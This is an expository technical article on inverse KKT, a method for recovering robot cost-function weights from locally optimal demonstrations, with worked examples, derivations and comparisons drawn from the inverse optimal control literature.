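# Inverse KKT: recovering cost functions from locally optimal demonstrations

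## Demonstrations, cost functions and the KKT conditions

Inverse KKT is a method in robotics and control engineering for recovering a cost function from recorded motions. A cost function assigns a number to every motion a robot could make, with lower numbers for better motions, and a planning program can use it to search for the motion with the lowest number. In the inverse problem, someone has recorded a good motion but the cost function is unknown. KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, three mathematicians who stated the conditions that hold at the best solution of an optimisation problem with constraints. Users of the method assume that the recorded motion satisfies these conditions, at least nearly, and look for the cost function under which the motion violates them least.

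A simpler way to teach a robot by example would be to record a trajectory (the positions of all its joints over time) and play it back. But a recorded door opening fits only one door position, starting posture and final angle. If the door is moved by ten centimetres, the gripper misses it. A cost function that penalises jerky movement and the difference between the door's actual and desired angles still applies, because the robot can minimise it again using the door's new position.

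Movement primitives copy a demonstration less literally, storing it in parametrised form so that the robot can stretch its duration or move its end point. In *Inverse KKT*, Englert, Vien and Toussaint (2017) grant that primitives are efficient to learn and need no model of the environment. They argue that where a model is available, a cost function generalises better because it represents the task more abstractly, and they point to robots that slide a box from new starting positions and open a door to new angles. The robot needs a model because, to minimise a cost over future motions, it has to predict what each motion would do to the door.

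Engineers can also write the cost function by hand. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) describes turning a complex goal into an objective function as challenging and the tuning as delicate. These difficulties are the usual reason for inferring the function from demonstrations instead.

### Two names and a short lineage

Control engineers mostly call the problem inverse optimal control, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, use the terms as synonyms. Rickenbach and colleagues suggest that the two could be distinguished by how the problem is described. Work on inverse reinforcement learning often models the data with a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to a next state with some probability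 and earns a reward (the negative of a cost). This model allows for suboptimal behaviour from the start. Many results in inverse optimal control are for deterministic problems, where the KKT conditions naturally accommodate inequality constraints. The distinction is not strict, and the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists inverse KKT under inverse reinforcement learning but describes it as inverse optimal control.

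The question is older than robot learning. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law, a fixed rule that turns a system's measured state into a control action, and looked for every performance index for which that law is optimal. He gave a complete analysis under narrow assumptions: a linear system with constant coefficients, a linear control law, measurable states, quadratic losses and a single control variable. Kalman also knew the whole control law, whereas a person teaching a robot supplies a few recordings.

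Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the question for Markov decision processes. They characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and one of their three algorithms needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. They also found that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy, which still persists. They addressed it with a heuristic that prefers rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

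Explicit constraints became prominent with *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, 2011), which treats a consumer or a controller as solving a convex optimisation problem with known constraints and an unknown objective. It estimates the objective through another convex program, based on how far the observed decisions are from satisfying the KKT conditions. Englert and Toussaint applied the idea to robot trajectories in 2015 under the name inverse KKT, and extended it with Vien in 2017. They focused on manipulation, where the robot has to touch things and the constraints are therefore part of the skill. More recently, *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) uses a KKT-based inverse problem to recover unknown constraints from video.

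### The forward problem

An inverse method needs a statement of what the demonstrator was solving. This is the forward problem. In the form that Englert and colleagues use, the trajectory x lists the robot's configuration at each of T time steps, so an arm with seven joints and 50 time steps gives 350 numbers to choose. A second set of numbers, y, describes the environment: where the door is, where the box should end up. The initial configuration is fixed. The problem is then

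```
minimise over x    f(x, y, w) = Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)²
subject to         g(x, y) ≤ 0
                   h(x, y) = 0
```

Each φᵢ is a feature, a known function of the trajectory, and its weight wᵢ says how much that feature matters. The functions g and h collect the inequality and equality constraints. Typical entries for a robot arm look like this:

| Part of the problem | Robot example | Expression |
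| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature | Acceleration of a joint | (xₜ − 2xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂) / (time step)² |
| Feature | Distance to a target at the end | hand position at time T − object position |
| Inequality constraint | Joint limit | joint angle − largest allowed angle ≤ 0 |
| Equality constraint | Contact with a handle | hand position − handle position = 0 |

Englert and colleagues make contact a constraint rather than another feature with a large weight on the gap between hand and handle, because minimising a cost does not guarantee that it reaches zero. A hand two millimetres from the handle cannot open the door.

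Rickenbach and colleagues instead write the cost as a weighted sum of unsquared features. They optimise over control inputs as well as states, with the system's equation of motion as an equality constraint at every step. In both versions, the features and constraints are given and only the weights are unknown. The data for the inverse problem are one or more demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories x̂, each paired with the y of its scene. A teacher can produce them by controlling the robot remotely or by guiding its arm by hand.

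In the smallest possible instance, the trajectory is a single number x. A point starts at 0 on a line, with a target at 1, and stops at x. One feature is the distance travelled, φ₁ = x, and the other is the offset from the target, φ₂ = x − 1. The cost is w₁x² + w₂(x − 1)², and its minimum lies at x = w₂/(w₁ + w₂). With w₁ = 0.25 and w₂ = 0.75, the point stops at 0.75. A wall at 0.6 adds the constraint x − 0.6 ≤ 0, which moves the minimum to the wall, at x = 0.6.

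### The Lagrangian and the four conditions

Without constraints, calculus gives a simple test for a minimum: the gradient of the cost is zero there. The wall breaks the test. At 0.6 the cost still slopes downward towards the target, and yet 0.6 is the best allowed position. The Lagrangian repairs this by adding every constraint to the cost, each multiplied by a number of its own:

```
L(x, λ, ν) = Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)² + Σⱼ λⱼ gⱼ(x, y) + Σₖ νₖ hₖ(x, y)
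```

The λⱼ and νₖ are the multipliers of the inequality and equality constraints. The KKT conditions say that multipliers exist for which four things hold at x:

```
stationarity               ∇ₓ L(x, λ, ν) = 0
primal feasibility         g(x, y) ≤ 0  and  h(x, y) = 0
dual feasibility           λ ≥ 0
complementary slackness    λⱼ gⱼ(x, y) = 0  for every j
```

Kuhn and Tucker published the KKT conditions in 1951. According to the MIT lecture notes *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*, people learned only later that Karush had stated the same conditions in an unpublished 1939 master's thesis.

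The course page *Local Optimality Conditions* explains stationarity as a balance of forces. A ball rolls down the slope of the cost until it meets a fence, and it rests where the fence's push cancels the pull of gravity. In the example, the slope of the cost at 0.6 is 2 · 0.25 · 0.6 + 2 · 0.75 · (0.6 − 1) = −0.3. The wall's gradient is 1, so the multiplier that restores the balance is λ = 0.3. A multiplier measures how hard its constraint pushes. It also measures how much the best achievable cost would fall if the constraint were loosened. Moving the wall outward by 0.01 would lower that cost by about 0.003, which is λ times the shift.

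Primal feasibility requires only that the trajectory satisfy the constraints. Dual feasibility requires that λ not be negative, because an inequality constraint acts like a fence, which can push the ball back but cannot pull it. For equality constraints, ν may be positive or negative. The same page compares these constraints to a rail that the ball has to follow, which can push from either side.

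Complementary slackness requires that, for each inequality, either the constraint is active (gⱼ = 0) or its multiplier is zero. If the wall stood at 0.9, the point would stop at 0.75 as before, and λ would be 0. This condition makes the forward problem hard. As the TU Berlin lecture slides *Non-Linear Mathematical Programs & KKT* point out, m inequalities allow on the order of 2ᵐ combinations of active and inactive constraints, and a solver that knew the right combination in advance could treat the active constraints as equalities.

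In the inverse problem, we know which constraints are active, at least on clean data. The constraint functions do not depend on the weights, so Englert and colleagues evaluate them on the demonstration to find the active ones. Primal feasibility can also be dropped, since it contains none of the unknowns. This leaves stationarity and the sign conditions on the λ's. For a fixed demonstration, the stationarity equations are linear in w, λ and ν. The multipliers have to stay in those equations. Someone who saw the point stop at 0.6 and overlooked the wall would set the slope of the cost alone to zero and infer weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of the true 0.25 and 0.75.

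An optimum must satisfy the KKT conditions only under a constraint qualification, which requires the constraints to behave regularly at that point. A common qualification for equality constraints is that their gradients are linearly independent. Under this condition, according to a theorem in Stanford's control course *AA 203* (2025), exactly one vector of multipliers balances the cost gradient at a local minimum. A poorly written contact constraint can violate the condition. If the constraint is "the squared distance between hand and handle equals zero", its gradient is zero at contact, so no multiplier produces any force and stationarity can fail even at an optimum. Using three separate equations, one for each coordinate of hand minus handle, usually avoids the problem.

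### The stationarity residual

Recorded motions rarely balance exactly. The stationarity residual is whatever force is left over, the gradient of the Lagrangian at the demonstration:

```
r(w, λ, ν) = 2 J(x̂)ᵀ diag(w) φ(x̂) + J_g(x̂)ᵀ λ + J_h(x̂)ᵀ ν
```

Here J, J_g and J_h are the Jacobians (matrices of first derivatives) of the features, inequality constraints and equality constraints, and diag(w) is the diagonal matrix of the weights. The residual has one entry for each number in the trajectory. Englert and colleagues use the squared length of the residual as the error of a demonstration and sum the errors over all demonstrations, each of which has its own multipliers.

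Keshavarz and colleagues define four residuals. Two measure violations of the inequality and equality constraints, and these depend on the data but not on the weights. The other two measure violations of stationarity and complementary slackness. They call a decision approximately optimal if the first two residuals are close to zero and some choice of multipliers makes the other two close to zero.

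The residual has the units of a slope, cost per unit of movement, so a small residual does not by itself mean that the demonstration is close to the optimal trajectory. On the line without the wall, with weights 0.25 and 0.75, a demonstration that stops at x̂ = 0.7 has a residual of 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.1 and is 0.05 from the optimum at 0.75. Multiplying both weights by ten changes the residual to −1 but does not move the optimum. In this example the magnitude of the residual is the distance times the curvature of the cost, so where the cost is nearly flat, a demonstration can be far from the optimum and still have a residual near zero.

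### Global optimum, local optimum, stationary point

A global optimum is a feasible trajectory such that no other feasible trajectory has lower cost. A local optimum is one such that no feasible trajectory close to it has lower cost, though a distant one may. In a constrained problem, a stationary point is a trajectory at which the KKT conditions hold for some multipliers. Every global optimum is also a local one, and under a constraint qualification every local optimum is stationary. The converses fail in general, and a stationary point may even be a maximum. For the unconstrained case, Boedecker and Diehl, in *MPC and RL*, give the usual sufficient test for a local optimum: the gradient is zero and the matrix of second derivatives is positive definite. In convex problems, the KKT conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a global optimum, given a constraint qualification, and Keshavarz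 and colleagues use this fact throughout.

Robot motion optimization problems are seldom convex. For example, an arm can pass a post on the left or the right, but the average of the two motions runs through the post. Each side has its own best trajectory, and one is usually worse than the other.

Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route. Her driving is locally optimal because no small change to the steering would improve it, even though a different road would have been quicker. Assuming global optimality would mean assuming that she had compared all the routes, while local optimality requires only that she drove well on the one she took. Levine and Koltun call local optimality the strictly less restrictive assumption. They also point out that, although getting stuck in a local optimum is a defect in a planner, an inverse method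 that considers only the neighbourhood of the demonstration can learn from examples that other methods have to reject. For complex tasks, people may find such examples easier to give.

We learn less from a demonstration if we assume only that it is locally optimal. If the driver's route were globally optimal, we could infer that every road she declined was worse under her cost function, and each comparison would narrow down the weights. With only local optimality, the roads she declined provide no evidence about the weights.

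KKT methods rely on this weaker assumption. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), for instance, assumes that each demonstration is a locally optimal solution of the demonstrator's forward problem, so multipliers satisfying the four conditions must exist. The assumption is still hard for a human arm to meet, because it covers every small deviation at every time step, including tremor. Rickenbach and colleagues note that truly optimal demonstrations are often unavailable because people produced the motion or sensors added noise.

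For a single clean demonstration, the choice of fitting criterion hardly matters. If the point on the unobstructed line stops at 0.7, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 bring the stationarity residual to zero and also put the optimum exactly on the demonstration. With several imperfect demonstrations, no weights fit all of them exactly, so one has to decide what counts as a good fit. Inverse KKT minimizes the stationarity residual at the demonstrations. Trajectory fitting minimizes the distance between the demonstrated trajectory and the trajectory that is optimal under the weights. The probabilistic approach maximizes the probability of the recorded behaviour, under a model in which the demonstrator errs but favours low-cost motions.

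## Choosing weights that minimise the stationarity residual

Inverse KKT can find the weights without running a planner. The stationarity residual depends on the gradients of the features and constraints at the demonstration, which a computer can evaluate once, before the search for weights begins. During the search, these gradients are fixed numbers that the unknown weights and multipliers only multiply. Another way to test a guess at the weights is to run a planner with them and compare the planned motion with the recorded one, but for an arm with seven joints and 50 time steps, each guess then requires a constrained optimisation over 350 numbers.

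### Why the problem is convex

Keshavarz and colleagues start from N observed decisions, each made under known circumstances, such as a list of prices or the current state of a machine. They write the unknown objective as a weighted sum of basis functions fᵢ, which play the part of the squared features. Of their four residuals, only those for stationarity and complementary slackness contain unknowns. At an observed decision x̂, these are

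```
r_stat = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇fᵢ(x̂) + Σⱼ λⱼ ∇gⱼ(x̂) + Aᵀν
r_comp = ( λ₁ g₁(x̂), ..., λₘ gₘ(x̂) )
```

where A is the matrix of the linear equality constraints. The inverse problem is to minimise the sum of a penalty on these two residuals over all N decisions. The decisions share the weights but not the multipliers. The λ's must be non-negative, and the weights must lie in a convex set that expresses what the modeller already knows about them.

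This problem is jointly convex in the weights and multipliers. With x̂ fixed, both residuals are linear in w, λ and ν, and a sum of convex penalties on linear expressions is convex. Any local minimum is therefore global, so the solver does not need a good starting point. If x were also unknown, wᵢ would multiply ∇fᵢ(x), and the stationarity residual would no longer be linear in the unknowns, so this argument would not hold.

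The penalty must be convex, non-negative, and zero only when both residuals are zero. Keshavarz and colleagues use the squared length in their examples and list alternatives such as the Huber function, which grows only linearly for large residuals, so a few bad observations have less influence. If the minimum penalty is zero and the observed decisions satisfy the constraints, every decision is exactly optimal for the recovered objective. If many residuals stay large, Keshavarz and colleagues conclude that the assumed optimisation problem is a poor model of the process.

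In one example, Keshavarz and colleagues replace a controller with one that needs less computation. The original uses receding horizon control, which plans several steps ahead at every time step, applies the first input and then plans again. The replacement looks one step ahead and adds a quadratic estimate zᵀPz of all later costs, where z is the predicted next state. The cost of the current step is known, and the matrix P takes the place of the weights. They simulated a noisy system with ten states and four inputs for 1,000 steps under the original controller and fitted P to the first 100. Under the same disturbances, the replacement had an average cost of 173.4, against 173.0 for the original.

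This is good evidence that a recovered objective can stand in for a more elaborate planner. It is harder to judge how demanding the test was, because the inputs could not exceed 0.1 while the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and Keshavarz and colleagues give no figure for the same system without control. There was also no true P to compare with, so the test measured how the controller behaved, not whether the method can recover a known cost.

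### Least squares and a walking path

Keshavarz and colleagues require the forward problem to be convex as well. Puydupin-Jamin, Johnson and Bretl (2012) drop that requirement in *A Convex Approach to Inverse Optimal Control*. The inverse problem is convex because the cost is linear in the weights, even if it is not convex in the trajectory. When the forward problem is not convex, however, a zero residual shows only that the demonstration is stationary.

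Inverse KKT splits the cost into a known part and a part with unknown weights, and allows only equality constraints. Without inequalities, there are no sign conditions or complementary slackness, so the inverse problem becomes ordinary linear regression. If the vector z contains the weights and multipliers, the residual is Mz − b, where M holds the gradients that z multiplies and −b is the gradient of the known part. The z that minimises the squared residual solves the normal equations MᵀMz = Mᵀb, which takes one linear solve.

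Their test system is a unicycle, a point with a heading that can drive forward and turn. The cost at each step is the squared turning rate, with its weight fixed at 1, plus c times the squared forward speed, where c is unknown. They simulated paths with c = 3.7 and averaged 60 noisy measurements for each test. Once the path had enough points, the method recovered c in 0.032 seconds on a 2.5 GHz processor.

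Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues then fitted the same model to motion-capture recordings of people walking through a gymnasium to a porch. In this model, the KKT conditions give the speed and turning rate at each step from the current multipliers, and the next multipliers from the current ones. The starting position and the first multipliers therefore determine the whole path, so the researchers could rebuild the predicted path from them without calling a planner. The path missed the porch at first because they had left the end-point constraint out of the residual, so they corrected the first multipliers by gradient descent. The whole procedure took 0.076 seconds for one walk.

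The rebuilt path followed the recorded one only roughly, which they attribute to the simplicity of the unicycle model. Estimating c from 15 recorded walks took 16 seconds and gave visibly better predictions than estimating it from one. They show these comparisons as plots, without numerical errors.

### Continuous time, and a comparison with methods that plan

Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, carry the idea over to motions in continuous time. The multipliers of the equation of motion ẋ = f(x, u) become a curve p(t), called the costate. Stationarity becomes two equations that must hold at every moment:

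```
ṗ + ∇ₓ(wᵀφ) + (∇ₓf)ᵀ p = 0
    ∇ᵤ(wᵀφ) + (∇ᵤf)ᵀ p = 0
```

On a recorded motion the left-hand sides are not exactly zero. Johnson and colleagues choose the weights w and the curve p(t) that minimise the squared length of these expressions, integrated over the motion. Both are linear in w, p and ṗ, so this is a standard linear-quadratic control problem with ṗ as the control input. Solving a single differential equation, the Riccati equation, gives the smallest achievable residual as a quadratic form in w and p(0). With one weight fixed, minimising that form takes one least-squares step.

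They compared this method with three that solve the forward problem repeatedly. The bilevel method of Mombaur and colleagues searches for the weights whose optimal trajectory lies closest to the demonstration. The max-margin method of Abbeel and Ng and the maximum-margin planning of Ratliff and colleagues look for a cost function that is lower for the demonstration than for alternative trajectories by a margin. The test systems were a linear system with a quadratic cost, a unicycle, and an elastic rod held at both ends, with the rod's stiffnesses as the unknown weights. Each method received one noise-free optimal trajectory and the correct features. The figures are averages over 50 trials.

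| System | Measure | Mombaur | Abbeel and Ng | Ratliff | Residual method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Seconds | 280 | 68 | 117 | 4 |
| Linear | Forward problems solved | 129 | 28 | 48 | 0 |
| Linear | Error in weights | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.00000006 |
| Unicycle | Seconds | 448 | 63 | 280 | 2 |
| Unicycle | Forward problems solved | 133 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Unicycle | Error in weights | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.00003 |
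| Elastic rod | Seconds | 95 | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| Elastic rod | Forward problems solved | 71 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Elastic rod | Error in weights | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.00004 |

These conditions favour a method that relies on exact stationarity. The two margin methods are also designed to match the demonstrator's accumulated feature values, which different weights can do equally well, so a large error in the weights counts less against them. For the bilevel method, Johnson and colleagues used a general-purpose simplex search from Matlab, although Mombaur and colleagues discuss faster algorithms. A better search would narrow the gap in computation time, but it would still have to plan a trajectory for every candidate set of weights.

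In a second test the true cost contained extra terms that the features could not express. When these terms were large, the four methods predicted the trajectory about equally well. As the terms shrank, the residual method kept improving on the linear system and the unicycle, while the other methods levelled off. On the rod all four levelled off, because the forward solver stopped before it reached the observed optimum. The residual method took a small fraction of the computing time of the others. Johnson and colleagues did not test noisy recordings, and their formulation does not include limits on states or inputs.

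### Eliminating the multipliers

Keeping a robot's hand on a door handle for 30 time steps adds at least 90 multipliers to the problem, one per coordinate at each time step. Englert and colleagues eliminate them algebraically. An example with two numbers shows each step of the elimination.

A point slides along the straight rail x₁ + x₂ = 2, and its target (2, 2) lies off the rail. The forward problem is to minimise w₁(x₁ − 2)² + w₂(x₂ − 2)² on the rail, so the weights determine which coordinate gets closer to 2. With equal weights the point would stop at (1, 1), but the demonstration stops at (1.5, 0.5).

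The loss is the squared length of the stationarity residual:

```
ℓ(w, λ) = ‖ 2 Jᵀ diag(w) Φ + J_cᵀ λ ‖²
```

Here Φ is the vector of all feature values, J_c stacks J_g and J_h, and λ now holds the multipliers of both kinds of constraint. On the rail, the gradient of the cost at the demonstration is (−w₁, −3w₂) and the gradient of the constraint is (1, 1). If ν is the rail's single multiplier, the loss is (ν − w₁)² + (ν − 3w₂)².

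Since diag(w)Φ and diag(Φ)w are the same vector, we can move the weights to the end of the product and write the cost gradient as Bw, where B = 2Jᵀdiag(Φ). Each column of B is the gradient of one squared feature. In the rail example, B is the diagonal matrix with entries −1 and −3.

Now hold w fixed and ask which multipliers make the loss smallest. Inactive constraints have multipliers of zero by complementary slackness, so only the rows of J_c that belong to active constraints matter. Call that smaller matrix J̃. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to λ to zero gives

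```
λ(w) = −(J̃ J̃ᵀ)⁻¹ J̃ B w
```

For the rail this is ν = (w₁ + 3w₂)/2, the average of the two pushes that the constraint has to balance. Inserting the formula into the residual leaves

```
residual = P B w,    P = I − J̃ᵀ (J̃ J̃ᵀ)⁻¹ J̃
```

The matrix P is a projection that removes the part of the cost gradient that pushes against the active constraints and keeps the part along the directions in which the trajectory is still free to move. The constraint multipliers can cancel only the part that P removes, so only the part that remains counts as evidence against the weights. In the example, the two entries of PBw are −(0.5w₁ − 1.5w₂) and 0.5w₁ − 1.5w₂.

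A projection of this kind is symmetric and has no further effect when applied twice, so the squared length simplifies to a quadratic form:

```
ℓ(w) = wᵀ Bᵀ P B w = wᵀ Λ w
```

For the rail, Λ has the rows (0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 4.5), and the loss is 2(0.5w₁ − 1.5w₂)². With several demonstrations, we add their Λ matrices. The size of the sum depends only on the number of weights, so ten weights give a ten-by-ten matrix however many demonstrations there are. The loss ℓ is convex because it is a quadratic form and, as a squared length, is never negative.

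The inverse problem that Englert and colleagues solve is then

```
minimise over w    wᵀ Λ w
subject to         w ≥ 0,   Σᵢ wᵢ = 1
```

This is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly and reliably. On the rail, the loss is zero wherever w₁ = 3w₂, and the only such weights that sum to 1 are (0.75, 0.25). These weights fit the demonstrator's behaviour, since the first coordinate stopped 0.5 from its target and the second 1.5, as if the first mattered three times as much. Minimising the recovered cost on the rail returns the point (1.5, 0.5).

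The formula gives the multiplier ν = 0.75. As with the wall in the one-dimensional example, this is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost falls as the constraint is loosened, so shifting the rail to x₁ + x₂ = 2.01 would lower that cost by about 0.0075.

The elimination requires inverting J̃J̃ᵀ, which is possible only if the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent. This is the constraint qualification mentioned earlier. Englert and colleagues give a similar condition, that the active constraints at any time step must not restrict more degrees of freedom than the system has.

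The formula for λ(w) can also give an active inequality a negative multiplier. In the example of the point on a line that stops at a wall at 0.6, there is one coordinate and one active constraint, so P is zero and every choice of weights has zero loss, including weights for which moving away from the wall would lower the cost. Keeping the condition λ ≥ 0, as the program of Keshavarz and colleagues does, would at least restrict w₁ to 0.4 or less when the weights sum to 1. Equality constraints such as contacts do not have this problem, because their multipliers may have either sign.

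### Ruling out the empty answer

If all weights and multipliers are zero, the residual is zero for any demonstration, because a cost function that is zero everywhere makes every motion optimal. Even when the demonstrations do not fit exactly, dividing all weights by ten divides the loss by a hundred, so an unrestricted solver would shrink the weights towards zero. All these methods therefore fix the scale of the cost, since the scale does not affect the optimal trajectory.

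One option is to fix a single weight at 1. Keshavarz and colleagues do so where they know part of the objective, such as the price a consumer pays, and Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues fix the weight on turning in their unicycle model. Englert and colleagues object that the regression of Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues does not itself rule out an all-zero solution or negative weights. If the cost has no known part, b is zero and so is the solution, and even with a known part the recovered weights can be negative. Fixing a weight at 1 also assumes that the feature's true weight is not zero, since no rescaling can turn zero into 1.

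The other common option is to require non-negative weights that sum to 1, as in the quadratic program above. This does not single out a feature in advance, but it depends on units, because measuring a distance in millimetres instead of metres divides the weight on its square by a million. Englert and colleagues (2015) required a sum of at least 1. This gives the same answer whenever the minimum loss is positive, because shrinking the weights until they sum to 1 lowers the loss.

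In an earlier workshop paper, *Inverse KKT Motion Optimization*, Englert and Toussaint required the squared length of the weight vector to be at least 1. This makes the set of allowed weights non-convex, because it is the region outside a ball. Using Newton's method, they still recovered the seven weights of a simulated box-sliding cost to within 1 per cent, although the largest weight was a thousand times the smallest.

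When some weights fit all demonstrations exactly, every normalisation that allows them picks the same weights up to scale. When none do, the normalisation influences the answer. Suppose a second demonstration on the rail stops at (1, 1), which calls for equal weights. The total loss is then 0.5(w₁ − 3w₂)² + 2(w₁ − w₂)², and no non-zero weights bring it to zero:

| Normalisation | Recovered ratio w₁ : w₂ | Optimal x₁ under these weights |
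| --- | --- | --- |
| w₁ + w₂ = 1 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| w₁ = 1 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| w₂ = 1 | 1.40 | 1.17 |

Fixing one weight lets the solver reduce the loss by shrinking the other. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 gives the midpoint between the demonstrations here only because the curvature of the cost along this rail is proportional to w₁ + w₂. In general, the choice of normalisation affects the recovered weights, so a paper that reports them should also report its normalisation.

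The weights (−0.75, −0.25) also bring the loss on the rail to zero, but they make the demonstration the worst nearby point instead of the best. Requiring non-negative weights prevents this when the features and constraints are linear in the trajectory, because a sum of squares of linear functions with non-negative weights is convex. With nonlinear features, such as the position of a hand as a function of joint angles, the demonstration can still be a saddle point or a maximum.

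Some trivial solutions satisfy both conditions. Keshavarz and colleagues point to combinations of basis functions that add up to a constant. A feature that the constraints hold fixed has the same effect. If contact with a handle is a constraint and the distance to the handle is also a feature, the projection removes that feature's gradient, so putting all the weight on it gives zero loss. A feature φ that is zero in every demonstration also gives zero loss, since the gradient of φ² is 2φ∇φ. If every recorded motion ends exactly on its target, a cost that penalises only the final distance therefore fits them all perfectly, but it doesn't specify how to reach the target. Englert and colleagues partly avoid this problem by turning features with the same value in all demonstrations into equality constraints.

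### Weights that change over time

In many tasks, a feature matters only for part of the motion. For example, a gripper's orientation matters as it closes on a handle but may be irrelevant a second earlier. The quadratic program can include a separate weight for each feature at every time step, but the number of unknowns then grows quickly. In an example from Englert and colleagues, 10 features and 300 time steps require 3,000 weights.

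Inverse KKT reduces the number of unknowns by writing w = Aθ, where A is a fixed matrix and θ a shorter list of parameters. The loss becomes θᵀAᵀΛAθ, still a convex quadratic form. With a suitable A, a feature can have a constant weight, a weight that is non-zero only at chosen moments, or a smooth weight profile made of overlapping bumps (radial basis functions) whose heights are the parameters.

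A profile can also be a single bell curve with unknown height, centre and width. It has only these three parameters, and its centre would show when the feature matters most. But the weights depend nonlinearly on the centre and width, so the problem is no longer convex, and Englert and colleagues had to restart a general nonlinear solver from several initial guesses.

They compared three such parametrisations on synthetic data. A simulated arm with seven joints had to keep its hand near a target between time steps 25 and 30 of a 50-step motion. They solved the forward problem with known weights to produce three demonstrations and then tried to recover the weight profile:

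| Profile | Parameters | Convex | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate weight at each step | 50 | Yes | Found the active period |
| 30 evenly spaced bumps | 30 | Yes | Found it, with some weight outside it |
| One bell curve | 3 | No | Found it, with some weight outside it, after restarts |

Englert and colleagues consider the extra weight reasonable, since the hand is still close to the target just before and after the active period. They prefer the 30 bumps, which keep the problem convex and can form more complicated profiles. The test shows that the program can identify when a feature matters if the demonstrations are exactly optimal. When Englert and colleagues added noise to the same demonstrations, the errors grew with the noise.

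Another way to obtain time-varying weights is to cut the motion into windows and estimate one set of weights for each. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for human reaching, with seven candidate costs and equal time windows, though it does not use inverse KKT. Solving a separate residual problem for each window is risky when the windows are short, because there may be too few equations to determine the weights. Each additional time step adds one stationarity equation per state and per input, but also one unknown multiplier per state, so the net gain is one equation per input. A unicycle has two inputs and so gains two equations per step. Its windows must be long enough for these net equations to outnumber the weights and the multipliers left over at the window's boundary.

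*Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018) found this weakness in simulation. On a linear system with a quadratic cost and three unknown weights, the estimates from KKT-based methods depended strongly on where in the motion the observations began. The paper attributes this to the joint search over weights and multipliers, which is likely to have several solutions, and to the observation window, which leaves out later behaviour that the demonstrator was already preparing for. Fitting a smooth weight profile to the whole trajectory avoids both problems but requires an assumption about the profile's shape.

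### A kernel in place of features

All of this presupposes that someone has written down the right features. Englert and colleagues also propose a version that needs none. It builds the cost at each time step from a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two states are:

```
cₜ(x) = Σ_d αₜ⁽ᵈ⁾ k(x̂ₜ⁽ᵈ⁾, x)
```

The sum runs over the demonstrations d, and the coefficients α replace the weights. The gradient of this cost is linear in α, so the same projection gives a loss αᵀΩα, with Ω in place of Λ. The coefficients must sum to 1, and the problem is again a convex quadratic program.

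The version without features performed poorly in its one test, where a point in the plane had to travel between two positions in six time steps and touch a line on the way. It was trained on four motions and tested on eight. The error, measured as the sum of absolute differences from the correct motion, was 0.95 in training and 66 in testing. The version with features had errors of 0.03 and 0.47.

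Englert and colleagues blame the simple kernel at each time step and suggest combining several kernels. Judging from the formulas, there may be another cause. Their kernel is largest at the demonstrated state and falls off around it, so a positive coefficient creates a peak in the cost where the robot should go. The gradient is zero at a maximum as well as at a minimum, and there is no sign condition on α to rule out a maximum. The version with features guards against this by using non-negative weights on squared features.

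### Where convexity ends

For the program to be convex, the unknowns must enter the residual linearly and the set of allowed values must be convex. Several natural extensions violate one of these conditions.

| Change to the problem | Convex? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant weights, or profiles of the form w = Aθ | Yes | The residual stays linear in the unknowns |
| Kernel coefficients | Yes | The residual stays linear in the unknowns |
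| Unknown centre or width of a weight profile | No | These parameters enter nonlinearly |
| Unknown target or shape inside a feature | Generally no | The weight multiplies a function of another unknown |
| Squared length of w at least 1 | No | The allowed weights lie outside a ball |
| Unknown constraint directions | No | The multipliers multiply other unknowns |

The last row describes the setting of *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023), where the cost is known and the unknowns are linear constraints on the states. The stationarity equation then contains the product of a constraint's coefficients and its multiplier, so it is linear in either one when the other is fixed, but not in both together.

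Favouring solutions with few non-zero weights can also break convexity or shift the recovered weights. The usual method, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, has no effect here because that sum is always 1 for non-negative weights that sum to 1. Englert and colleagues mention two alternatives. One replaces the normalisation with Σᵢ wᵢᵖ = 1 for p greater than 2, which makes the allowed set a curved, non-convex surface. The other subtracts wᵀw from the loss, which favours concentrated weights but can make the loss concave in directions where Λ is nearly flat. In the rail example, the problem stays convex with this term, but the answer moves from (0.75, 0.25) to about (0.83, 0.17), even though the demonstration was perfect.

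### What the method needs instead of a planner

The convex program takes little compute to solve, but it requires accurate derivatives of every feature at the demonstration. These are simple for joint positions. Studies of human movement often use features such as jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) or the rate of change of joint torques, whose derivatives are complicated for a body of many linked segments.

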